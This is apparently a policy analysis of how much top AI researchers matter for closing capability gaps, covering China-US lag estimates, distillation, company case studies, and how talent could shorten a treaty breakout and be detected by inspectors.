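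The lasting damage from losing scientists seems more likely to carry over to AI. German departments suffered for decades because they hired weaker people after the dismissals, and that mechanism isn't specific to the 1930s. Frontier labs also depend on prominent researchers to recruit others. A lab can use money to recover some of what it loses, which German universities could not do.

The biggest difference is that AI research depends on chips, which companies can buy. A lab that gains a hundred good researchers can usually rent more chips for them, and one that loses them can spend part of their former salaries on more experiments. Chemists' employers had some of this freedom, and the number of inventors in their fields grew. Mathematics departments had a nearly fixed number of posts, and the newcomers took some of them from Americans. Export controls or a chip cap would make AI more like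 mathematics, because additional researchers would have to compete for the same chips.

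## Do countries and companies with more top researchers catch up sooner?

China's capability lag behind the United States shrank from about 14 months in spring 2024 to probably between four and eight months in mid-2026. Over roughly the same years, its share of top AI researchers rose from 27 to 41 percent. More researchers may have helped, but China also started late, had fewer chips and learned a great deal from American models. Among companies, Meta is the clearest test of sudden hiring. Its recruits, together with everything else that changed there, probably saved it at most about seven months.

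### How far behind China has been

Epoch AI tracks the lag with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of standard tests (benchmarks) into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. China's lag on a given day is the time since the best American score was last no higher than China's best score as of that day. Epoch AI treats scores within a point of each other as equal.

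From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that led the index was American, and Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and never fell below four months. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old, so the lag had not shrunk steadily. The lag grows by a month every month until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops.

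For 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, so this is almost the same comparison. Since January the best open models have been four months behind on average. But they have also been 8 points behind, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024:

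8 ÷ 14 × 12 months = 6.9 months

The two answers differ because the frontier moves in jumps. If an American lab beats the old record by 8 points, a Chinese lab that had matched the old record at once falls 8 points behind, but its lag in months starts again from zero.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), measures China's lag both backwards and forwards. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had an estimated ECI of 155.5, a level the American frontier had reached 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April, scored about 161, and the analyst's trend line projects that Chinese models will reach that level in March 2027, a lag of 11 months. The forward-looking lag is more relevant to a capability timeline, but it is still a forecast.

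### Why the measures disagree

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro looked only two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used questions that were not public.

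CAISI's method treats models as students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a more convenient scale. V4-Pro scored 800 on that scale, and GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

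That average combines very different results across subjects. In one mathematics contest, V4-Pro solved 97 percent of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 100 percent. In an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The unpublished test is better evidence because companies can prepare for a public one, deliberately or not.

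The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which measures only skill at cyberattacks, puts two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier. Open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as a model released four months earlier, but in a simulated attack on a company network it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse in that attack than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier when it was released, so DeepSeek may be more than seven months behind.

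Newer Chinese models have not clearly narrowed the cyber gap further. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 a week after its release. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, it never ran code of the attacker's choice, while the best American models did so for 20 on average. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a gap of 6-7 months for GLM-5.3, using a version of the ECI that covers only cyber skills.

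The gap looks much smaller on measures of everyday usefulness. Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The analyst scaling01 put K3 only about 1.5 months behind on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, but argues that the index gives too much weight to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents.

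Some comparisons cannot be converted into months. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) describes a Bloomberg Intelligence report that puts the US-China gap on the LiveBench test at 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. When the leading scores are this close to the maximum, a difference of two points can represent a lot of progress or very little. By late 2026 the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best American model scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. That is a gap of 28 percent, though the index had recently changed its tests.

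Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the gap from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the result as 4.4 months. Mozilla also calculated that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, whereas on scaling01's ECI trend lines they never would. These forecasts are unreliable mainly because small differences between fitted growth rates change them greatly, though Mozilla also campaigns for open models.

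| Source | Models compared | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, 2023–2025 | ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, 2026 | ECI | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI's own set of tests | About 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Estimated ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 |
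| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber version of ECI | 6 to 7 |
| Mozilla | Open and closed, 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, went further than any of these in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", which the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* summarises. Kimi K3's cyber results count against that claim. So does its score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it did worse than an American model that was already seven months old.

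American labs may also be further ahead than tests of released models can show. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its release, and scaling01 suspects that American labs were holding back stronger models. Even so, the lag in released models has very probably shrunk since 2024. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a gap that narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months.

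### Did the growth in talent cause the lag to shrink?

Between the 2022 and 2025 conferences, China's share of top researchers rose by 13.5 percentage points. Its lag behind the frontier fell by roughly six to ten months between spring 2024 and mid-2026. That works out to about half a month or more per percentage point, but the added talent may not have caused the fall, since anything else that grew in China during those years, such as spending on data centres, would fit it just as well.

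The lag in early 2024 was also unusually long because many Chinese companies had just started. Moonshot and DeepSeek both started in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A new company can narrow the gap a lot in its first two years by buying chips and reading other people's papers, even if the country's supply of researchers doesn't change.

The timing also doesn't fit especially well with the idea that having more top researchers helps a country or company catch up sooner. DeepSeek matched o1 in January 2025, when many of the researchers in Carnegie's 2025 sample were still students. A doctoral student who published a first paper in 2025 can't have done much to make that happen sooner.

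A country's share of top researchers also combines people who work for competing companies. When CAISI evaluated an earlier Kimi model in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese developers were reaching the domestic frontier. That may be a sign of strength, but it also spreads researchers and scarce chips across many labs. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. China can therefore lead in top researchers while each of its labs is much smaller than its American rivals.

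Top researchers also go where the money and chips are, so simply comparing places by their number of top researchers would credit researchers with some progress that was due to chips. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, says Chinese labs struggle to attract people from the US because they can't offer enough compute for experiments and pay roughly an eighth as much. Epoch AI estimated that early-career researchers at Chinese labs earn about half as much, so the pay gap may be widest for senior people.

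### What Chinese lab leaders say holds them back

Chinese lab leaders mostly blame chips for their lag behind American labs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said so in 2024, and others agreed at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was at most a 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. He explained that American labs could devote enormous computing power to research, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers.

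Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned at the same event that the gap might be widening. By June he was more optimistic, and told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's top AI model before the end of the year (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*).

Only Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, emphasized people much. He named chipmaking equipment as an obstacle, but he also thought China had too few researchers willing to take risks on entirely new approaches. If he is right, China has plenty of the talent that the conference surveys count but lacks a kind they don't measure.

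Lab leaders have an interest in making these statements, because blaming chips avoids criticising their own staff and gives the government a reason to help. But the hardware figures support the statements. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's new Rubin chip can do 50 quadrillion, according to Tom's Hardware.

Good researchers who are short of chips may also work on making models cheaper. CAISI found that V4-Pro cost less to run than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. A country's capability lag does not reflect such differences in cost.

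### Training on rivals' outputs

A lab can shorten its lag by distillation, which means sending many questions to a better model and training its own model to produce similar answers. It can also use the better model to grade its own model's attempts, and reward those that score well. In both cases the lab avoids much of the expensive work of learning what a good answer looks like.

A lab that relies on distilling a better model will always lag behind the lab that built it, because that model has to be available first. We would expect a steady lag of a few months from labs that copy, but also from labs that independently rediscover what others have done.

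Nobody knows how much of China's progress came from distillation. Anthropic attributes 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Yet CAISI singled out models from Moonshot and DeepSeek as China's best, whereas MiniMax should have been the strongest of the three if distillation explained most of a lab's success. However, Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects, and a few well-chosen questions may help a lab more than millions of ordinary ones.

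scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for a sudden acceleration. On the Artificial Analysis index, the fastest Chinese labs began to improve more quickly than American ones between August and October 2025. The analyst doesn't put much trust in this method, because Chinese labs could also have sped up by training for the skills the index tests, or because following is easier than leading.

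The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at cyberattacks than at other tasks. The British and American testers compared K3 with American models after switching off those models' safeguards against requests for cyberattacks. The public versions have these safeguards on, so a lab that copied their answers would collect refusals instead of working attacks. But Moonshot may instead have spent little effort on cyber skills.

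Open publication also helps followers, but leaders benefit from it too. When an American lab adopts a method that DeepSeek has published, DeepSeek's researchers have sped up the whole field without reducing China's lag, so the lag understates their contribution.

Late in 2026 the US Department of Commerce began tightening its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies, and American labs began making their models harder to copy through distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai allegedly delayed releases because it had lost access to chips, and that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six.

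This is close to an ideal test, since Chinese labs' access to chips and opportunities to copy changed while their researchers stayed where they were. If the lag grows to nine months, losing both would have set Chinese labs back by about three to six months. But that estimate is still a forecast, the two restrictions arrived together, and new American models raised the frontier at about the same time.

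### How quickly new companies reached the frontier

New companies allow a different comparison because each starts with no models and a small team. The measure is the time from a company's founding to its first model within 5 ECI points of the best one available. Five points is about four months of progress at the current rate. The scores are Epoch AI's, except those for Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, which are scaling01's. Claude Fable 5 was the best public model when K3 came out.

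| Company and founding date | Model | Months since founding | ECI | Points behind the best | Training compute (calculations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2021 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | About 41 | 130.0 | About 0 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| xAI, March 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 | 138.7 | 4 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Moonshot, March 2023 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 32 | 145.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
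| Moonshot | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 40 | About 155.5 | About 4.5 | – |
| Mistral, April 2023 | Mistral Medium 3, May 2025 | 25 | 134.9 | 12 | – |

xAI was the fastest by this yardstick. Elon Musk founded it with 11 researchers and engineers, many of them from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading labs. Mistral, a French company, started a month later with three founders from DeepMind and Meta. Both teams had excellent backgrounds, but by the end of 2024 xAI had raised about $12 billion and Mistral little more than $1 billion. xAI used its money to build one of the world's largest clusters of AI chips. The difference in results therefore points to chips and money at least as much as to talent, though xAI could also afford to hire more people.

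Other comparisons in the table suggest that skill matters more than chips. Kimi K2 Thinking came out nine months after Grok 3 and scored 6 points higher, with about an eightieth of the training compute. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute required to a third each year, nine months of progress explains only about a 2.3-fold reduction. Better methods and copying must each account for some of the rest. The two are also different kinds of model, since K2 Thinking reasons at length before it answers and the Grok 3 version in the table does not.

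OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and scored almost 3 points higher, with roughly an eighth of the training compute by Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI labels both compute figures speculative. If they are roughly right, a new company with a very large cluster can reach the frontier even if its methods aren't the best.

Small changes in how catching up is measured can change these results considerably. Kimi K2 Thinking misses the 5-point limit by a third of a point, so a limit of 6 would cut Moonshot's time from 40 months to 32. Including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, would put Kimi K3 outside the 5-point limit too. Anthropic's 41 months may also be too long. The company released its first Claude model in March 2023, about 26 months after its founding, when the frontier was rising more slowly, so 5 points meant a much longer lag.

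### Meta after its hiring spree

Meta is the best case for studying sudden hiring because it already had plenty of chips. In April 2025 its Llama 4 Maverick scored 132.7, about 12 points below the best model at the time. An American model had first passed that score the previous September, so Meta was almost seven months behind. DeepSeek had far fewer chips, but its R1 had scored 139.3 in January, so evidently Meta wasn't held back by hardware.

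In June 2025 Meta began recruiting researchers from its rivals for very large sums. It also paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new lab. The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. By late 2026 Meta was among the American companies that outscored every Chinese lab on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Tom's Hardware.

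Meta recovered, but it had originally been just under seven months behind the frontier. Even if Muse Spark had exactly matched the frontier, the new researchers couldn't have saved Meta more time than that, unless it would otherwise have fallen further behind, as a demoralised lab might well have done.

The true saving was probably smaller, because a lot changed besides the staff. Meta greatly increased its spending on data centres, reorganised its AI work and stopped releasing its best model openly. Other labs had spent the year showing how to train reasoning models, and Meta could copy their methods. Meta also hired because Llama 4 had gone badly, and companies often do better after an unusually bad result even if they change nothing.

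A new team of prominent researchers took ten months from the first hires to release Muse Spark, even with almost unlimited money and chips already in place.

### Tencent and ByteDance

Two Chinese companies made similar bets on individual leaders. ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui from Google in early 2025, and Tencent named Yao Shunyu its chief AI scientist in December 2025. If one exceptional person could quickly bring a large company to the frontier, both companies should have stood out by late 2026.

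In the comparisons above, countries and companies with more top researchers didn't catch up sooner. In July 2026, scaling01 plotted Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai as China's frontier labs, and Tom's Hardware later named the same four and Xiaomi. Neither list included Tencent or ByteDance. Yao had been at Tencent for less than a year, which may be too short to make a difference, but Wu had been at ByteDance for nearly two years.

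Being left off these lists is weak evidence of failure, because both lists mostly cover companies known for open models, and ByteDance keeps its strongest models closed. The Business Times reports that ByteDance's Doubao makes more money than any other Chinese AI app, so the company may care less about topping benchmarks. Both companies were also buying chips and hiring many other people, so it would be hard to isolate Wu's or Yao's influence even with perfect scores.

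### Chips and money in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have plenty of money and growing supplies of chips, but train few top researchers. Neither has produced a frontier model, which might suggest that money and chips alone aren't enough to reach the frontier.

The UAE's Technology Innovation Institute, which recruits researchers from around the world, released Falcon-40B in 2023. The model scored 101.7 on Epoch AI's index, 24 points below GPT-4, but was trained with about a ninetieth of the compute. MPT-30B, by the American company MosaicML, used slightly less compute than Falcon-40B and scored 97.2. The margins of error for those two scores overlap, so the team hired in Abu Dhabi seems to have done about as well as an American one with similar compute.

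Large numbers of the best chips came later. The United States required licences for exports to the region and waited until November 2025 to approve up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each for the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, which was then only six months old. Both countries also plan to use much of their new capacity to serve customers or host foreign companies such as OpenAI. Neither country has yet combined enough chips, enough researchers and a serious attempt to train a frontier model, so we can't tell from their record which of these they lacked most.

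Europe employs many more top researchers than the Gulf, but scaling01 sees no serious European attempt to compete at the frontier. A government or company has to choose to spend its talent and money on frontier models, and surveys of researchers don't measure that choice.

### What limits can these cases set?

A lag can put an upper limit on the effect of talent only when the other important differences push in the same direction. They did at Meta, which gained researchers, chips and other labs' methods together, so none of these can have contributed more than the whole recovery. DeepSeek had fewer staff and fewer chips than Anthropic, and its V3.2 scored 5.3 points lower than Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, equivalent to a lag of about five months. Neither disadvantage can have delayed it by much more than that, but this limit holds only if DeepSeek could copy what others had done.

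China as a whole has more top researchers than the United States but fewer chips, so we can't tell from its lag alone how much its talent helps, however accurately we measure the lag. If talent shortened the lag by ten months and the shortage of chips lengthened it by 16, China would be six months behind. It would also be six months behind if talent shortened the lag by one month and the shortage lengthened it by seven.

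More companies would help, but far more than exist. The three that met the yardstick took 23, 40 and 41 months, which gives a standard deviation of about 10. If we compared n companies with strong teams and n with weaker ones, the margin of error on the difference in their average times would be roughly:

1.96 × 10 × √(2 / n) months

With two companies in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 20 months either way. We would need about 85 companies in each group to measure the difference to within three months, but only about a dozen in the world have come close to the frontier.

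Following each lab over several years, as researchers join and leave, would produce more observations. But labs copy one another, so ten labs provide less evidence than ten independent experiments would. Most labs also keep their headcounts and research compute secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a lab sped up because of the people it hired or the chips it bought.

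## How much could a talent advantage shorten a breakout when chips are capped equally?

If a breakout takes 12 months and half of that goes to improving methods, a state that doubled its effective researchers (the number adjusted for skill and duplicated work) might finish one and a half to two months sooner with the same chips. That gain is modest, but inspectors who only count chips would miss it. The gain could be much larger if the state had worked out its methods before the breakout began.

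### Which stages can researchers speed up?

A state that abandons an agreement has to gather or build chips, improve its methods, train the model and test it. The times in the table are assumptions that add up to 12 months.

| Stage | Assumed time | How better researchers could help |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering chips | 1 month | Make scattered chips work together |
| Improving methods | 6 months | Choose better experiments and learn more from each |
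| Training | 3 months | Avoid failed runs |
| Testing | 2 months | Find and fix faults sooner |

The one-month estimate for chips assumes that the state already has them and only needs to expel the inspectors. Scher and colleagues, who drafted their treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, think a breakout might take a decade or more if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them. They prefer to supervise the chips so that people can keep using existing AI.

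Researchers could do little to help a state build a chip factory faster, but they could help it use hardware it had hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that developers can spread training over small sites and consumer hardware by using methods that need little communication between chips.

The length of the training stage depends mainly on how many calculations the chips must do. A state could delay the run to improve its methods and make the run shorter, but it would rarely finish sooner. If methods improve threefold a year, another month of research makes the run about 9 percent shorter, which saves more than a month only if the run would have lasted over 11 months.

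### A worked example

The production function that combines researchers with computing power shows how much faster the methods stage could go. Suppose both inputs have equal weight, the amount of compute is fixed and the elasticity of substitution is between 0.5 and 2. Doubling the researchers then makes progress 1.33 to 1.46 times as fast:

methods stage: 6 ÷ 1.46 = 4.1 months, or 6 ÷ 1.33 = 4.5 months

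whole breakout: 6 + 4.1 = 10.1 months, or 6 + 4.5 = 10.5 months

The last column of the next table shows what happens if methods take 11 of the 12 months.

| Effective researchers | Methods stage | Whole breakout | Whole breakout if methods take 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 8.2 to 9 months | 14.2 to 15 months | 16.1 to 17.5 months |
| Unchanged | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |
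| Twice as many | 4.1 to 4.5 months | 10.1 to 10.5 months | 8.5 to 9.3 months |

These figures are not estimates for any real country. Nobody knows how long a breakout would take or how much of that time would be spent on methods, and the equal weights are an assumption. If researchers had a weight of 0.2, doubling their number would cut the total only to between 11.1 and 11.4 months.

The effect could even be zero. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments, so extra researchers would save no time. The paper makes this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the model simple, so zero is best treated as a lower limit.

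In Carnegie's survey, China has about 1.2 times as many top researchers as the United States, which is far less than double. With equal weights, that advantage would shorten a breakout by about two weeks, if conference authors were equally good in both countries and all of them joined the effort.

Shortening a breakout by even a few weeks could matter if the other side has little time to spare. In Gan's model of a pause, a leader keeps its lead only if it detects a secret advance and restarts its own programme before the follower catches up. If detection takes six months and the response another four, the leader has two months to spare against a 12-month breakout. Doubling the follower's researchers would cut that margin to between a few days and two weeks.

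Gan also calculates how good monitoring must be. If discoveries come at random but at a steady average rate, and the response is immediate, inspectors need:

average time to detection = breakout time ÷ ln(1 ÷ accepted risk of missing it)

To keep that risk at 10 percent, inspectors would have to detect a 12-month breakout after 5.2 months on average. For the state with twice the researchers, that average falls to about 4.5 months. So in this example, the talent advantage gives inspectors roughly three weeks less to detect a breakout.

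### Working out the methods in advance

A state might improve its methods before the breakout. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had taken less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

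MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, because smaller clusters are increasingly hard to find and few hobbyists own that many chips. Training a model with 10²⁴ calculations, the draft's limit, would take two years on 16 H100s, so a cluster that size is little use for building a dangerous model. But by Barnett's count, it would be enough to develop about half of the innovations.

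If a state could do half of its methods work in advance, its breakout would take nine months instead of 12. That would save more time than doubling the number of researchers. A talented team would gain more from this head start, since it would get further with a few chips. If the agreement capped chips but left research legal, the team could do this work openly.

Barnett's figure probably overstates how much a small cluster can achieve, because it gives every innovation the same weight, and some of the most valuable ones bring large gains only in large models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also cites people in the industry who say that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at scale. A team with 16 chips could therefore start the breakout with a long list of promising methods and still need months on a large cluster to find out which ones work.

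### Why inspectors might not see the advantage

Chips need buildings and electricity, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. A skilled team has no comparable physical footprint, and an unpublished method may fit on a page, so both are harder to detect.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens and Fischl-Lanzoni, 2026) provides evidence that such hidden differences exist. It found that 14 to 18 percent of the differences in language models' performance depend on which company built them, after allowing for compute and for progress that all companies share. Better datasets can explain some of this, so it isn't a measure of talent alone. Growth in compute mattered far more, but an equal cap would remove that difference and leave the others. The study could measure the effect only because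 the companies had released their models. During a pause there would be no new frontier models to compare.

Gan shows that breakout times can change while everything visible stays the same. In the main example, both sides stop improving their models but keep adding chips. After two years, the follower would need 5.7 months to catch up instead of 12, although the gap between their models hasn't changed. A chip cap would prevent this, but a state could still shorten its breakout just as invisibly by training or recruiting better researchers.

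The people who matter most may also be too few to show up in surveys. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and report a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical. David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI research lab, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a frontier model with an enormous amount of compute. If he is right, a state could double its number of such people by gaining a few dozen.

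A count of who works where today could also be misleading because researchers abroad may go home in a crisis. If all the Chinese-origin researchers in Carnegie's sample who work in the United States returned, China would have 30 percent more top researchers and the US 36 percent fewer. Suppose each side would otherwise need 12 months, with half of it for methods:

China: 11.2 to 11.3 months

United States: 13.4 to 13.7 months

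Most of this gap comes from the US losing these researchers rather than from China gaining them. If the US barred them from an emergency project on security grounds, it would create most of the gap even if none of them left the country.

A complete return is very unlikely, since most established researchers from China have stayed abroad through years of political tension. But an open breakout would be a much greater shock than those tensions. China could also call on its citizens to return, and both governments could close their borders to researchers who wanted to leave.

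### What Flyorov noticed in 1942

Inspectors can't measure talent directly, but they might notice when researchers start to behave differently. The best-known precedent dates from 1942, when Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, came across recent foreign scientific journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin to recommend a Soviet bomb programme. The army released him from the front in 1943, after intelligence confirmed that the Western project existed.

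Flyorov had a particular reason to notice the silence, because American physicists had not responded to the discovery he and Konstantin Petrzhak made in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without any outside trigger. Igor Golovin, who worked with the head of the Soviet programme, later said this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. JF Ptak Science Books quotes his remark from a book by the American weapons scientist Herbert York.

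Nuclear physicists had published freely until shortly before, so their silence suggested that a project existed, but not how far it had got. Frontier AI labs already publish little, so a researcher who stops writing papers may simply have taken a job at one.

A rough calculation shows how much this weakens the signal. Suppose inspectors think there is a 2 percent chance that a state is running a secret project. They then notice that 30 of its leading authors have stopped publishing, which would happen in 90 percent of cases with a secret project. If it would happen in only 1 percent of cases without one, the chance of a secret project rises to about 65 percent:

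(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.65

If authors stop publishing for ordinary reasons in, say, 10 percent of cases, the chance is only about 16 percent, which might justify a closer look but not an accusation.

The signal would probably work better in China than in the United States, because researchers in China have more reason to publish. An American project could recruit from labs whose staff had already stopped publishing. A government that knew about the method could defeat it by having its secret researchers keep publishing harmless results.

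### Other signs of a secret project

Professional profiles, recruitment and travel might reveal a project that publications do not. Inspectors could look for dozens of specialists leaving their jobs within a few weeks, online profiles that are no longer updated, or repeated trips to a town with no known laboratory. Each of these has innocent explanations, such as a new start-up, but they would be more convincing together, especially if the town had also begun to use much more electricity.

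Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify limits on AI research. One is checking financial records for signs that an organisation is hiring researchers or renting chips. Another is monitoring published research, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear science. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects.

Inspectors could also interview researchers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says human sources such as interviews, spies and leaks could be used within a year, much sooner than many technical checks. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could have a representative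 in the room to prevent misconduct. But a researcher who knows about a secret project is unlikely to mention it in front of an official from the government running it.

Whistleblowers avoid that problem if they have a safe way to report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation. Suppose each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of doing so during the breakout. The chance that at least one of them reports it is:

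300 employees: 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ = 78%

30 employees: 1 − 0.995³⁰ = 14%

A state with better researchers could use a smaller team, so talent could make a breakout both faster and harder to detect. The state would also choose people it trusted, which would lower both figures.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 87 percent of the whistleblowers it studied had apparently moral reasons for reporting, though many also had other motives. Only 13 percent reported anonymously, and four of the 30 received death threats. The cases came from lists of notable whistleblowers, so we can't tell from them how many people saw wrongdoing and kept quiet. Still, they suggest that protection may encourage whistleblowers at least as much as money. MIRI's draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but researchers whose governments have banned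 them from leaving the country couldn't easily accept it.

### Declaring researchers or working together

An agreement could require each party to declare its research staff as well as its chips. MIRI's draft comes close to this. Each country would have an agency that stays in touch with researchers in fields near the forbidden ones, and an international body could monitor where people with relevant experience work. American and Chinese auditors could also work permanently inside high-risk organisations. The United States has stationed resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978, so permanent inspection is practical.

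A list of names would help inspectors notice when people disappeared, but it would not show how good each researcher was. Foreign intelligence services could also use it to choose whom to recruit or threaten, so governments might leave out the people who mattered most.

Joint research projects would give each side a better idea of the other's ability, because people who work together soon learn who is good. They would also spread tacit knowledge and so narrow the gap between the teams, but the drawback is that they would do this by making the weaker team stronger. If one state could break out in 10 months and the other in 15, a successful joint project might bring both to 10. Britain's wartime mission to Los Alamos likewise helped its later bomb programme. A project on AI safety would be less risky than one on capabilities, though some skills are useful for both.

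### Paying scientists to do other work

When the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons scientists lost their jobs or went unpaid, and Western governments feared they would sell their skills to other countries. The International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994, paid the scientists to work on peaceful projects with foreign partners. A centre in Ukraine had the same purpose. Under a 1992 law, the US also offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons or other advanced technology.

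Scher and colleagues cite the Center as a precedent for monitoring where researchers work and for giving those who lose their jobs under an agreement a reason not to join forbidden projects. AI researchers would cost far more to support than unpaid Soviet physicists did. Paying 5,000 people $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion annually, though governments might still consider that cheap for such an important agreement.

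The Center is a weaker model for preventing a breakout by one of the parties. It was meant to stop scientists from helping other countries after their own government could no longer pay them. In a breakout, the researchers' own government would recruit them, and it could offer money, appeal to patriotism or order them to take part. A grant from an international body would not outweigh that for many people. Such grants would be more useful against companies and smaller states that wanted to hire researchers idled by a pause.

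### Limiting research

The most direct remedy is to restrict the research itself. MIRI's draft would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train outside monitored data centres, and the design and manufacture of more efficient AI chips. An international body would decide which work was forbidden and which could continue under supervision. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

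A ban would prevent states from openly improving their methods before a breakout, and might discourage most people from doing so secretly. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If the ban lasted for years, researchers would lose some of their tacit knowledge.

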